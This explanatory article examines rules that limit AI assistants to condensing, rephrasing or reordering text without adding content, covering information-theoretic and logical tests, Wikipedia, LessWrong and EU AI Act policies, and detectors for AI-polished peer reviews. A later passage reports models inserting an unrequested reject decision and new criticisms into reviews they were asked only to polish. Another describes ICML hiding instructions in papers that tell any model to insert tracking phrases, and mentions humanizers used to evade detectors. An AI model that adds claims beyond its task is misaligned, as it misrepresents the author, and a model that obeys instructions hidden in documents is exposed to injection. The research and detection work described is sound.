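# Restricting AI assistants to operations that add no information

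## What it means for an operation on text to add nothing

A language model is a program that writes by predicting, one fragment at a time, what text is likely to come next. Developers train it on enormous collections of writing, which sets its weights (or parameters), the billions of adjustable numbers that turn an input into a prediction. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude run on language models. People use them to write new text, and also to shorten, clarify or translate existing text. One proposed design rule for work on existing text lets the model condense, rephrase or reorder it but never add content, so that anyone can check the output against the input.

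The *source* is the text the model receives, and a reader judges the output against it. An *addition* is anything the output states that the source does not support, and an *omission* is anything in the source that the output leaves out. An operation is *non-increasing* if its output contains no additions. It may contain omissions, since summaries have to leave things out.

Selecting, deleting and reordering passages requires no new words. Condensing, rephrasing and translating do require them, and transcribing turns speech or handwriting into typed text. Researchers who study summaries call an output *extractive* if it consists only of passages copied from the source and *abstractive* if it uses new words. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *Abstractiveness Metrics for Evaluating Text Summarization*, note that abstractive models paraphrase and generalise, and sometimes introduce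 content with no basis in the source. Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-based Lossless Text Simplification*, built a tool that rephrases texts too difficult for their readers, including biomedical papers. Their abstract uses the term "minimally lossy", a weaker claim than the "lossless" in their title.

When a model expands a one-line instruction into a page, anything beyond that line is either padding or material that did not come from the person who wrote the instruction. Alpert (2026) suggests that people tempted to use AI to turn a short prompt into a long document consider sharing the prompt instead.

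Nobody has settled what "adding nothing" means exactly. Information theory, logic and the study of communication each suggest a test, and the tests disagree often enough to matter. A short invented source makes the disagreements visible:

> (S1) Of 100 adults given the drug, 60 recovered within a week. (S2) Of 100 given a placebo, 50 did. (S3) Two people on the drug had a rash. (S4) The authors say a larger trial is needed.

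### The statistical test

Information theory measures how much one thing reveals about another. The *mutual information* between X and Y, written I(X;Y), is the number of bits by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X, where one bit settles one evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The *data-processing inequality* concerns a chain: some state of the world X shapes a record Y, and someone then computes Z from Y alone. In that case

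I(X;Z) ≤ I(X;Y).

No processing of the record can increase the information it carries about the world. The statistical test is based on this principle and defines an operation as adding nothing if its output carries no more information about the world than the source.

If the four possible combinations (drug or placebo, recovered or not) are equally likely for a patient in a trial, the patient's full record X holds 2 bits. A note Y that keeps only "recovered" or "not recovered" holds 1 bit about X, so nothing written from the note alone can hold more than 1 bit about X. If a copyist tosses a coin to fill in the missing treatment and writes "recovered, on the drug", the new document has 2 bits of content but still only 1 bit about the patient, because the coin is no more accurate than a blind guess. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) makes the general point that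 processing generates information whenever one message can turn into several different ones, but that this information is irrelevant to anything earlier in the chain. This is a problem for a rule against additions, because the copyist has invented a treatment for a real patient without changing the measured information about that patient.

The theorem requires Z to come from Y alone, or, as *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) puts it, "in the absence of additional information sources". A language model's output doesn't meet this condition, because it depends on the model's weights as well as the source, and the weights come from text about the same world. Similarly, if the copyist looks the patient up in the hospital's register instead of tossing a coin, the document holds the full 2 bits, which doesn't refute the theorem because the theorem no longer applies.

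A model's weights can store a large amount of information. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, estimate that models in the GPT family can hold about 3.6 bits per parameter, and Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, gives a range of 2 to 4. At 3.6 bits, a model with 8 billion parameters could hold about 3.6 gigabytes of memorised material, while the drug-trial source has fewer than 200 characters. Li also argues that a fact such as the year a contest began cannot be derived from general knowledge and has to be stored. So if a summary contains a fact of that kind and the source text does not, the fact came from the weights or from a lucky guess.

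*On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of a summary that added information. A BBC article described the choice of a candidate for a London mayoral election without giving the election's year. One model's summary added the year, 2016, which was correct, but it also changed the candidate's name from Zac Goldsmith to "Zac Goldwin".

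The inequality formally applies to a language model, because the weights stay fixed while the model works and so count as part of the procedure. But this treats everything in the weights as already known, and a known fact carries zero bits, so the election year would not count as an addition. *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity* offers a version that counts the information in the procedure itself. It measures information by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a text. Running a program q on a text can then raise the text's information about something else by at most K(q), the length of the shortest description of q, up to a constant. K(q) is tiny for a program that sorts sentences, but for a language model q includes gigabytes of weights, so the bound permits nearly any addition.

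Processing can still help a reader with limited computing power. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, consider encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. By Shannon's measure, the encrypted and plain text hold the same information about the opponent's plans, since unlimited computing power could turn one into the other. A human reader can use only the plain text, so Xu and colleagues define *usable* information relative to a family V of prediction methods open to the reader. They measure how much seeing the text improves the reader's best available prediction, or H_V(answer) − H_V(answer | text). This equals ordinary mutual information if V contains every possible function, but if V contains only methods for reading plain language, decryption raises usable information from about zero. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in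 *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, similarly argue that computation can create information for an observer with limited computing power. Their example is AlphaZero, which started from little more than the rules of chess and ended with megabytes of chess strategy in its weights.

Nottingham, who admits to a lack of training in the field, objects in a blog post that choosing the function adds the new information. Brute-force decryption produces many gibberish results, and nobody can pick out the plain text without already knowing something about the language. The objection seems right, and it matters for language models because rewording always requires knowledge from outside the source. A translator needs a dictionary, and a simplifier needs a sense of which words are hard. A rule against additions therefore has to separate knowledge of the language, which every rewording needs, from claims about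 the subject, and counting bits cannot distinguish the two.

### The logical test

The logical test compares what the output and the source claim, regardless of where the output's claims came from. One text *entails* another if the first cannot be true without the second also being true. In an example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logical Consequence*, "Kelly is not both at home and at work" and "Kelly is at home" together entail that Kelly is not at work. An operation adds nothing under this test if the source entails the output, because every consequence of the output is then already a consequence of the source.

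Yehoshua Bar-Hillel and Rudolf Carnap made this idea measurable in 1952, in a theory described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Semantic Conceptions of Information* (2005). They defined a sentence's content as the set of possible worlds it rules out, meaning those in which it is false. Under this definition, an output passes the logical test exactly when it rules out no possibility that the source left open.

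In the drug trial, each of the two recovery counts could be any whole number from 0 to 100, which makes 101 × 101 = 10,201 combinations. S1 and S2 rule out all but one. "Ten more people recovered on the drug than on the placebo" leaves 91 combinations (10 and 0, 11 and 1, and so on up to 100 and 90). It rules out the other 10,110, all of which the source had already ruled out. It also leaves open 90 combinations that the source rules out, which is an omission.

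On this account a valid deduction never adds content, however surprising its conclusion. Philosophers call this the scandal of deduction. Bar-Hillel and Carnap answered that a conclusion may still be informative in a psychological sense, which varies from person to person and closely resembles usable information. The account mostly suits a rule against additions, since it lets a model subtract 50 from 60, but it would also let a model append a new theorem to a page of axioms. Contradictions cause a worse problem. A self-contradictory text rules out every possible world, so it entails everything, and a source with one contradiction would permit any output. Long documents do contain contradictions, so nobody can apply the definition to them literally.

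The test can also be stricter than people expect. S4 does not entail "A larger trial is needed", because people sometimes say false things. A verb such as "know" guarantees that the clause after it is true, but "say" and "hope" do not. A summary that drops "the authors say" therefore presents an opinion as a fact.

The logical test appeals to engineers because they can safely chain steps that pass it perfectly. Entailment is *transitive*, so if the source entails a condensed version, and the condensed version entails a translation of it, then the source entails the translation. Someone who has verified each step against the one before need not go back to the source. *NLI under the Microscope* (2025) also states that if a source entails a whole text, it must entail each valid single claim within it, so a reader can check a long output piece by piece.

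Language-processing research seldom uses the strict relation, however. It often relaxes "must be true" to "would be judged to be true", and the programs that test outputs for entailment use this looser version, which does not guarantee that a true statement leads only to true ones. For example, "this is a penguin" entails "this is a bird", which makes "this can fly" very likely, but the penguin cannot fly. S4 can drift in the same way through steps that many readers would accept: "The authors say a larger trial is needed" becomes "The authors consider the evidence incomplete", then "The authors are unsure whether the drug works", then "The authors doubt that the drug works".

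Models' answers are not reliably transitive either. *Empowering LLMs with Logical Reasoning* (2025) cites a question-answering model, Macaw, that answered yes when asked whether a sparrow is a bird and whether a bird has feet, but no when asked whether a sparrow has feet. *Exploring Transitivity in Neural NLI Models through Veridicality* (2021) trains a model separately on two inferences, from "someone knows that P" to P and from P to another sentence Q, and then tests it on the inference from "someone knows that P" to Q. Errors can accumulate in longer chains, as Mohamed, Geng and colleagues found with repeated machine translation in *LLM as a Broken Telephone*.

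### The communicative test

People often mean more than their words say. The philosopher H. P. Grice called this *implicature*, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature* gives an example. Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and she answers that she has to work. She has told him that she is not going, although her sentence does not mean that. Under the communicative test, such implied meaning counts as part of the source, and the output should give its reader only beliefs that the source's author meant to convey.

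This can be stricter than the logical test. "At least 40 of the 100 adults on the drug recovered within a week" follows from S1, since 60 is at least 40, but most readers would conclude that the number was 40 or a little higher. It can also be more lenient. "Barb is not going" does not follow from her words, because people sometimes skip work for parties, but it is what she meant, and a summary of the exchange without it would miss the point.

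A definition could reasonably include the author and the reader. Alpert judges a rewrite by what the writer was personally trying to communicate, and expects losses from any rewriter without a detailed picture of that. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) points out that the usual classifications of model errors compare the output with a reference text and leave out the reader. An invention that a reader notices and discounts gets the same label as one that a reader acts on.

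However, this makes the test hard to run. A program that compares the two documents can only guess at the author's intention and the reader's belief, because neither is in the text. Readers also differ. A statistician and a worried patient will form different beliefs from "60 of 100 recovered".

### Four outputs from the drug-trial source

| Output | Statistical test | Logical test | Communicative test |
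|---|---|---|---|
| "Ten more people recovered on the drug than on the placebo" | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| "The drug speeds recovery" | Pass, if computed from the source alone | Fail | Fail |
| S1 alone | Pass | Pass | Probably fail |
| S1 to S4 in a different order | Pass | Depends on the order | Depends on the order |

The sentence about ten more people is not in the source, but it follows by subtraction, and Maynez and colleagues explicitly exempt anything that a reader can infer from the document. However, the sentence omits "within a week", so a reader has to carry that limit over from S1. Read without that limit, the sentence would be an addition, because the source has no figures for later recoveries.

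"The drug speeds recovery" goes beyond the source in several ways, though it looks like a fair paraphrase. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, identify two of them. First, the sentence is a *generic*. It has no number or quantifier, so it describes the drug's effect in general rather than its effect on the 100 adults who took it. Generics are also vague about how many cases they cover ("children like sweets" could mean some, most or all). Second, the sentence is in the present tense, while S1 uses the past tense to report what happened to one sample. Their third type is a recommendation for action, which here would be "Doctors should prescribe the drug".

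"Speeds" adds the claim that the drug caused the difference, which the source does not establish. The source does not mention random assignment, and if the drug did nothing and 55% of people recovered, two groups of 100 would still differ by ten or more in about one trial in six. Yet the sentence passes the statistical test, because a program that prints "The drug speeds recovery" whenever the first count exceeds the second computes it from the source alone.

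S1 alone is an exact copy and adds nothing. But a reader who never learns that 50 people recovered on the placebo may well credit the drug with all 60 recoveries. The logical test cannot detect this kind of misleading selection.

Reordering can produce a falsehood with this source, though it seems the safest operation of all. Put S2 after S3 and the text reads: "Two people on the drug had a rash. Of 100 given a placebo, 50 did." "Did" now means "had a rash" instead of "recovered". Zhang, Wan and Bansal (2022), in *Extractive is not Faithful*, call the closely related fault with pronouns "incorrect coreference". In one of their examples, a news article explains that climbers leave rubbish on Mount Everest and continues, "That's why" an Indian army team plans to go up and collect it. An extractive summary dropped the sentences about rubbish, so "that" referred to most climbers' failure to reach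 the top. Mutual information does not detect the error from reordering, since anyone who knew how the sentences had moved could put them back. Writing S2 out in full before moving it ("Of 100 adults given a placebo, 50 recovered within a week") prevents the error, so even reordering sometimes needs a little rephrasing first.

### Faithfulness, factuality and the types of addition

None of the three tests requires the source to be true. An output is *faithful* if it agrees with the source and *factual* if it agrees with the world. The word "hallucination" is used for failures of both kinds, which causes a lot of confusion. *FaithBench* (2024) illustrates the difference with a passage stating that water has a smell. A summary of that passage that contains "water is odorless" is factual but unfaithful.

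*The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) formally defines the two standards for a model's answer and a reference text R. Under the faithfulness standard, an answer is hallucinated if R does not support every claim in it. Under the factual standard, it is hallucinated if at least one claim contradicts R, or is specific and untrue. The standards give the same result for a correct answer, a wrong answer, and a correct answer with a false detail attached. They give different results for a correct answer with a true detail that R lacks. In the drug-trial case, such a detail might be "Regulators usually want larger trials before they approve a drug".

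Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 question-and-answer pairs for factual correctness, and had models judge the same pairs. For most combinations of judging and answering model, the judge's verdicts were closer to the human labels when it was told to assess factual correctness instead of faithfulness. The researchers still accept that faithfulness is often the right standard for summaries.

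Additions also differ in whether they contradict the source or merely lack support in it. "Of 100 given a placebo, 70 recovered within a week" contradicts S2, while the source neither supports nor contradicts "All the adults were over 65." A reader can confirm a contradiction by comparing it with the passage it conflicts with, but to confirm an invention they must read the whole source and find no support for it. The usual terms are *intrinsic* for output that contradicts the source and *extrinsic* for output that the source cannot verify. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) illustrates them with an article reporting that the FDA, the American drug regulator, approved an Ebola vaccine in 2019. A summary saying that the FDA rejected the vaccine is intrinsic, and one mentioning Chinese trials of a COVID-19 vaccine, which the article doesn't discuss, is extrinsic.

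The terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" have shifted in meaning since Maynez and colleagues applied them to hallucinations in summaries. They classified hallucinations by where the material came from. An intrinsic hallucination misuses words and ideas that are in the document, and an extrinsic one adds material that is not. Their intrinsic examples include "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", from a summary of the election article. The article names Khan as a candidate and, in their words, "does not confirm" that he had been mayor. Under the later definition, an unconfirmed claim of this kind would count as extrinsic. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* describes intrinsic hallucinations as internal inconsistency. Comparing rates of "intrinsic" error between papers therefore requires checking how each paper defines the term.

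Whether a true addition is a fault is still disputed. Maynez and colleagues would accept one if it improves the summary and is consistent with the document and background knowledge, and they observe that the BBC journalists' own summaries often contained true information missing from the articles. A rule that allows only non-increasing operations rejects the true addition "2016" along with the wrong name "Zac Goldwin". A reader who had only the article could not confirm "2016" and would catch the wrong name only by checking it.

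## The case for allowing only such operations, and who has made it a rule

A rule that rejects "2016" along with "Zac Goldwin" loses some useful output, but its supporters accept this because they want output that somebody can check. The programmer Simon Willison (2023), in *Think of language models like ChatGPT as a “calculator for words”*, argued that many people mistakenly treat a chatbot as a search engine. A model cannot store every fact in its training text, but it answers every question anyway. Willison thinks language models are much better at manipulating language, so anyone who needs particular facts in the output should paste them into the prompt.

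Most of the uses on his list can be done without adding information, such as summarising an essay, answering a question from supplied paragraphs, and rewording a text to sound more professional. But the list also includes an anecdote about sea otters who run a kayak rental shop, so he was describing what models do well, not proposing to ban other uses.

In his post, Willison accepts an objection from Andy Baio that a calculator always gives the same answer to the same sum, while a language model words its reply a little differently each time it gets the same prompt. People can test a repeatable tool once and then trust it, but a model that summarised the drug trial correctly yesterday may write "The drug speeds recovery" today, so somebody has to check every output. Repeatability wouldn't make the output right, though. Developers can make a model nearly repeatable by having it always choose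 the most likely next fragment, and it would then repeat its mistakes too. The rule depends on readers being able to check a given output against the source, which they can do whether or not the model would write the same thing twice.

Anthony Bucci's objection, which Willison added in December 2023, is that a calculator has a well-defined set of uses and expected behaviours and a chatbot has neither. This seems more serious to me than it may look, because it concerns what the tool is for. A rule against additions would partly answer Bucci by narrowing the chatbot's job. The job would still be less well defined than arithmetic, since 50 + 10 has one right answer and the drug-trial source has many acceptable summaries.

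### Checking, knowledge and responsibility

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell made a similar case for scientists in *To protect science, we must use LLMs as zero-shot translators* (2023). An LLM is a large language model, and "zero-shot" means that the model has had no training specific to the task. The three researchers use "translation" to mean any conversion of accurate material from one form to another, such as turning data into code for a graph or rewriting a text in simpler language. They worry less about obvious inventions than about subtle, confidently stated inaccuracies, which can mislead experts as well as lay readers.

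Mittelstadt and colleagues illustrate the method with two prompts that asked ChatGPT 3.5 in October 2023 to summarize the GDPR, the European Union's data-protection law. One prompt included no source, and the model wrongly wrote that anyone processing personal data needs explicit consent. The other included a list of facts adapted from guidance by the UK's data-protection regulator, and the model correctly described consent as one of several legal grounds. One pair of prompts can't show how often the method works, but it does show why checking gets easier. A person with the list could have caught the mistake about consent by looking at the list, without needing to know the law.

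The list also made the model's own knowledge of the GDPR less important. This part of the case is weaker now, because ChatGPT 3.5 is several generations old and a current model may well summarise the GDPR correctly without the list. It still holds for facts that no model could have learned, such as the results of an unpublished trial.

Supplying the facts does not stop a model from adding others. Willison caught both Bing and Bard, two early chatbots with web search, inserting made-up material into text that should have come only from their search results. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept that even translation relies on some knowledge of the world. For example, a model that writes code for an obscure library (a collection of ready-made functions) may call functions that do not exist, unless the user also supplies the library's documentation. They also recommend expanding bullet points into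 prose, but this can add information because bullet points leave out the connections between them. A model that joins "60 of 100 recovered on the drug" to "50 of 100 recovered on the placebo" may add that the drug caused the difference. Their statement that the method "can ensure LLMs tell the truth" is therefore too strong, and they also say that it is no silver bullet.

The rule also keeps a person answerable for what a text claims. The moderators of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, make this argument in *New LessWrong Editor! (Also, an update to our LLM policy.)* (2026). They imagine a reader who asks why an author is so confident of some claim. The author has to admit that a model wrote the sentence and that, on rereading it, they aren't confident at all. If the model had only condensed or rephrased the author's draft, the author would already have considered every claim.

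European law uses a similar idea. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that organisations must label AI-generated text that they publish to inform people about matters of public interest. They can leave the label off if someone holds legal responsibility for publishing the text and either a person has reviewed its substance or an editor has control over it. A spelling check does not count as review.

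The argument from responsibility works only for an author's own draft. Someone who has a model summarise a stranger's paper can check the summary against the paper, but cannot explain why the stranger was so confident. The argument from checking requires a reader who has the source, which is the situation Willison and Mittelstadt and colleagues describe. The institutions that have written such rules mostly deal with authors who submit the output and keep the source to themselves.

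### Where three written rules draw the line

In 2026 English Wikipedia, LessWrong and the European Commission each published a rule that distinguishes light work on existing text from generating new text. Wikipedia forbids the heavier uses, LessWrong requires a visible label for them, and the EU requires a machine-readable mark. All five operations in the table can be done without adding information.

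| What the model does | Wikipedia | LessWrong | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects grammar | Allowed in an editor's own writing | No label | No mark |
| Translates | Allowed from another language's Wikipedia | Not mentioned | No mark |
| Transcribes speech | No exception for it | No label, if later edits are light | No mark |
| Rewords several sentences in a row | Forbidden | Label | Mark, if the meaning changes |
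| Summarises | Forbidden | Label | Mark |

Wikipedia's volunteer editors accepted a new rule on AI-generated content on 20 March 2026, after reports of problems with language models had begun to overwhelm the editors, according to 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content*. Information Age's *Wikipedia bans AI generated articles* gives the vote as 40 to 2, and other reports give 44 to 2. Adair's *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (2026) explains that the previous guideline had only prohibited generating new articles from scratch. The new rule prohibits using a model to generate or rewrite any article content, with two exceptions.

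Wikipedia editors may have a model suggest "basic copyedits to their own writing", as quoted in Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026). They may adopt some of the suggestions after reviewing them, provided that the model does not introduce "content of its own". They may also use a model to translate an article from another language's Wikipedia, though Engadget's *Wikipedia has banned AI-generated articles* adds that the editor must be sufficiently fluent.

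The phrase "content of its own" is close to the definition of an addition, but the rest of the exception is much stricter than a rule against additions. The editor must write the draft, the model may only make suggestions, and the suggestions must be basic. Even a perfectly faithful summary of a news report would break the rule. The wording also became narrower within days. A March copy of Wikipedia's guideline on writing articles with large language models has the earlier word, "refinements", which Adair also quotes, where Boing Boing has "basic copyedits". Restructuring a paragraph could count as a refinement, but hardly as a basic copyedit. The page is formally a "content guideline", which editors should generally follow but which allows exceptions.

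Wikipedia's editors justify the restriction by warning that a model can change a text's meaning so that the cited sources no longer support it. A sentence on Wikipedia has to agree with the reference it cites as well as with the editor's draft. For example, an editor might cite the drug trial and write "Ten more people recovered on the drug", and a model might change this to "Ten more people recovered thanks to the drug". Someone who has only the draft might accept this as a small improvement, but looking up the trial would show that it does not establish the cause.

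**LessWrong.** An earlier version of the site's rules, *Policy for LLM Writing on LessWrong*, required established users to vouch for everything they posted, leave out any information they had not verified, spend at least a minute on every 50 words, and avoid the stereotypical style of an AI assistant. First-time writers could not use AI text at all. The moderators later admitted that the clause about style had amounted to a ban, which they had enforced "very inconsistently" on existing users.

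The 2026 version requires authors to put "LLM output" in a block that names the model. This includes text that a person wrote and a model then substantially edited. It excludes text that a model edited lightly and anything a person writes in their own words, even if a model found the facts or developed the arguments. The rule is therefore almost the reverse of a rule against additions. An author can ask a model what drug regulators usually require and put the answer in their own words without a label, but needs a label if the model rewords a whole paragraph of theirs and adds nothing. The argument from responsibility explains the difference, because somebody who has put a claim in their own words has probably thought about whether they believe it.

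A footnote defines "substantially" as "We'll know it when we see it." In the comments, a member of the site's team said that changes to a few scattered sentences are light, but rewriting several sentences in a row or adding paragraphs is not. Moving sections around and transcribing a dictated draft are fine. Neel Nanda, a researcher who dictates his posts and has a model turn them into prose, suggested letting authors declare that they stand by a text as if they had written it themselves. The reply was that people are surprisingly bad at judging whether this is true, and that even respected users get it wrong too often.

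Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that provide AI systems to put machine-readable marks on AI-generated or manipulated text, images, audio and video. It exempts systems that only assist with standard editing, and systems that do not substantially alter the input or its meaning. The requirement took effect on 2 August 2026, and systems already on the market had until 2 December to comply. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover.

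The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), dated 20 July, explain which systems and edits are exempt from the Act's marking requirement. They are non-binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. Paragraph 65 excludes systems that merely reproduce, select or rank existing content, such as those that assemble music playlists, and internal systems that extract and structure data without summarising it. Paragraphs 90 to 92 exempt grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing, translation and transcription. Summaries need a mark, and so does paraphrasing that changes "style, structure and meaning" beyond minor correction.

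The Commission therefore excludes much of what a rule against additions would allow. A faithful summary contains nothing new, but the Commission classes it as a semantic change, along with inserting people into photographs. This is partly because Article 50(2) of the Act is meant to help people recognise AI-made content, and a faithful summary is still AI-made. Marking is also much milder than Wikipedia's prohibition, so a broad category does less harm.

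Even so, the line is hard to apply. A draft that the European Commission (2026) issued for consultation in May listed translations, along with summaries, among the changes that need a mark. By July translations were exempt, although a translation replaces every word and a paraphrase may replace only a few. The final text also describes the limit of standard editing in two ways. Paragraph 90 refers to changes that affect "meaning, style or intent", while the later example about paraphrase refers to style, structure *and* meaning. A livelier version of the drug-trial source that kept every figure would exceed standard editing under the first wording but might not under the second.

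Academic reviewing has rules closer to the principle. Several journals and conferences now let the experts who review submitted papers use a model to polish a review but not to supply its substance. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) lists the publisher Taylor & Francis and the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026 among them. EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing, allowed models for paraphrasing and proofreading but "not for the content of the (meta-)reviews". This rule is looser than Wikipedia's because it permits paraphrase. ICML 2025, another machine-learning conference, prohibited reviewers from using models at all.

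### Enforcing a polishing rule from the final text

A conference receives the polished review but never sees the draft, so even better software could not determine from the review alone whether the model added information. Suppose an editor receives this: "Of 100 adults given the drug, 60 recovered within a week. Regulators usually want larger trials." The model added nothing if the author's draft contained both sentences, but it broke the rule if the draft contained only the first. The submitted text is identical in both cases. Programs that detect AI writing estimate whether a model chose the words, which a polishing rule allows.

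Saha and colleagues measured how well such detectors work in practice. They began with 3,499 reviews from 2017 or earlier, which nobody could have written with a chatbot, and had models produce other versions with varying amounts of human input. For the polished versions, they gave a model only the human review and told it to improve the grammar and flow without changing the content. They discarded any result more than 1.25 times as long as the original. For another group, they gave the model the paper and the main points of a human review, which it expanded from 163 words to 679 on average. For the versions with the least human input, they gave the model only the paper and the conference's guidelines. The whole collection has 50,156 reviews.

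The two commercial detectors, Pangram and GPTZero, did best of the five tested. Both can label a text "AI", "Mixed" or "Human". The table shows how often each labeled the human reviews "AI", and how often it did so for the harder set of machine versions, which were generated with newer models and more varied prompts.

| Type of review | Pangram | GPTZero |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person | 0.0% | 1.0% |
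| Written by a person, polished by a model | 3.1% | 3.4% |
| Expanded by a model from a person's main points | 92.6% | 89.4% |
| Generated from the paper and guidelines | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The second row shows the false accusations, since these reviewers would have followed the rule. Saha and colleagues point out that NeurIPS 2025, a large AI conference, had more than 75,000 reviews, so an error rate of 3% could mean 2,250 wrongful accusations. That assumes every reviewer polishes with a model; if a fifth of them did, the figure would be 450. The risk also depends on which model a reviewer uses. Pangram labelled 0.5% of the reviews polished by GPT-5 as "AI", but 5.5% of those polished by a Qwen model.

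Lighter tools are less likely to get human writing labelled as AI. The researchers accepted every suggestion that Grammarly, a grammar-checking program, made on 100 human reviews. Pangram labelled 89 of the results "Human", 11 "Mixed" and none "AI". Translating reviews into another language and back was riskier. Pangram labelled at least 1% of the results "AI" for every combination of language and translation program.

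A complete ban would avoid some of these problems, because a conference could then penalise "Mixed" reviews as well. The conference would still miss many polished reviews if it used Pangram, which labelled 74.7% of them "Human". GPTZero labelled only 10.5% of them "Human", but it also flagged 1% of reviews written without AI.

Reviewers can also disguise AI text with a "humanizer", a program that paraphrases it to sound more human. This reduced the share of fully generated reviews that Pangram labelled "AI" from 100% to 44.6% on the easier part of the dataset. Running permitted, polished reviews through the humanizer also raised GPTZero's false-positive rate from 3.0% to 65.6%, so an honest reviewer who uses one to avoid suspicion may be wrongly flagged.

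LessWrong faces a similar problem because it automatically rejects posts that score above a threshold on its own detection system. Its moderators said in 2026 that they would lower the threshold. The error rates for peer reviews do not apply directly to LessWrong posts, because Saha and colleagues studied reviews of about 350 words and warn against applying their figures to longer documents.

### What models add when they polish

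Reviewers can also break a rule that allows only polishing without meaning to. Saha and colleagues found that models sometimes added content when asked only to improve a review's grammar and clarity. This happened more often when the prompt included the paper under review, lacked an instruction to preserve the technical content, or set a word limit longer than the draft. Models tended to write up to the limit.

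In the quoted parts of one human draft, the reviewer calls some of the results good, admits to not being an expert in the area, and asks how the system was trained. The "polished" version contains the words "Decision: Reject". It also includes a request for more detailed ablation studies (experiments that remove one component at a time) and doubts about a design choice, neither of which appears in the quoted draft. A reviewer who submitted this version without rereading it would have recommended rejection for reasons they had not considered.

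The same finding suggests a better way to detect violations than judging style. For its 2026 conference, ICML hid instructions in the papers it sent to reviewers. These told any model given the file to include in the review two phrases drawn at random from a list of 170,000. Saha and colleagues report that this exposed 795 reviews by 506 people who had agreed not to use a model, and that a person confirmed every case. They also report that ICML rejected 497 papers written by these reviewers.

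ICML used hidden phrases to enforce a complete ban, but the method may suit a polishing rule even better. Polishing requires only the draft, so a conference could forbid reviewers to upload the paper and use the phrases to find those who do. This would target one of the conditions under which models add content, and it would not flag reviewers who paste in only their own draft. However, reviewers who know about the phrases can delete them, and the method cannot detect when a model adds material from its weights.

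### What drafts and edit histories would change

If reviewers also submitted their drafts, a conference could check directly for additions. Saha and colleagues did this on a small scale while measuring how often polishing adds content. They gave Google's Gemini model pairs of drafts and polished reviews and asked whether the polished version contained technical information missing from the draft. To test Gemini's answers, two of the researchers judged 50 pairs independently and then settled their disagreements. Gemini matched their final verdict on 88% of the pairs. The two researchers' initial agreement score was 0.68, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce, so some cases are unclear even with both texts.

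An accuracy of 88% would be too low for automatic penalties. If one in twenty of NeurIPS's 75,000 reviews contained an addition, and the checker erred equally often in both directions, it would correctly flag 3,300 reviews and wrongly flag 8,550. But these mistakes would be much easier to correct than a style detector's, because a person can compare two short texts and see whether the reported content is new. A reviewer whose review Pangram labels "AI" has no such evidence to cite.

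A draft is useful as evidence only if the reviewer wrote it, and someone could generate a review, roughen it a little and submit that as the draft. A record of the writing process is harder to fake. LessWrong's new editor saves revisions automatically, and authors can restrict an AI assistant to leaving comments and suggested edits, which they accept or reject one at a time. Wikipedia's guideline also describes a model suggesting edits and a human editor deciding whether to accept them. If moderators could see those suggestions, they could tell which sentences came from the model. But no such record covers what happens outside LessWrong's editor, and an author can still copy a chatbot's sentences by hand. Wikipedia's public page histories have a similar gap, because they show every version that an editor saved but not the draft that the editor gave to a model beforehand.

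Requiring drafts from everyone would also create work and discourage candour, since reviewers may put things in a first draft that they would not want an editor to read. It would be less work to have reviewers keep their drafts and produce them only if somebody questions the review. Saha and colleagues worry that publicity about detector errors will let guilty reviewers claim to be innocent. Having to produce a draft would make that claim harder to sustain, and the honest reviewers among the 3% could use their drafts to defend themselves.

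## Building tools that can only select, delete or reorder

Detectors, drafts and edit histories help catch additions after a model has made them. Another approach prevents additions by limiting what the program can output. For example, a summariser might let the model reply only with sentence numbers. If the model answered "1, 2, 4" for the drug-trial source, ordinary code would print S1, S2 and S4. The model could choose badly, but it could not add "The drug speeds recovery", because the code would print only sentences from the source.

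This guarantee holds for both weak and strong models, and nobody has to search the output for invented sentences. But the program can only enforce rules about strings of characters, and an edit can satisfy those rules while changing the text's meaning. The table lists five designs from strictest to loosest, with an example of a faulty output that each one allows.

| Design | Guarantee | Faulty output it still allows |
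|---|---|---|
| Choose whole sentences | Every sentence is in the source | "Of 100 given a placebo, 50 did." (S2 alone) |
| Delete words | Every word is in the source, in its original order | "A larger trial is needed." |
| Tag words, with a few permitted insertions | Every new word is on a fixed list | "Two people on the drug had a rash, so the authors say a larger trial is needed." |
| Constrained decoding of quotations | Every quotation is in the source | [Of 100 given a placebo], [60 recovered within a week] |
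| Free text with checked quotations | Every quotation that passes the check is in the source | The drug cures most people: "60 recovered within a week" |

### Choosing whole sentences

A selection program scores the available sentences and keeps the best ones that fit a length limit. Wang, Wang and Xu (2026), in *Decoupling Generation and Selection for Budget-Constrained Faithful Summarization*, write this as an optimisation problem. Let u_i be the usefulness of sentence i and R_ij the overlap between sentences i and j. Let z_i be 1 if the program keeps sentence i and 0 if it doesn't. With room for B sentences, the program maximises

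Σ u_i z_i − α Σ R_ij z_i z_j, subject to Σ z_i ≤ B,

where the second sum runs over pairs of sentences and α sets the penalty for repetition.

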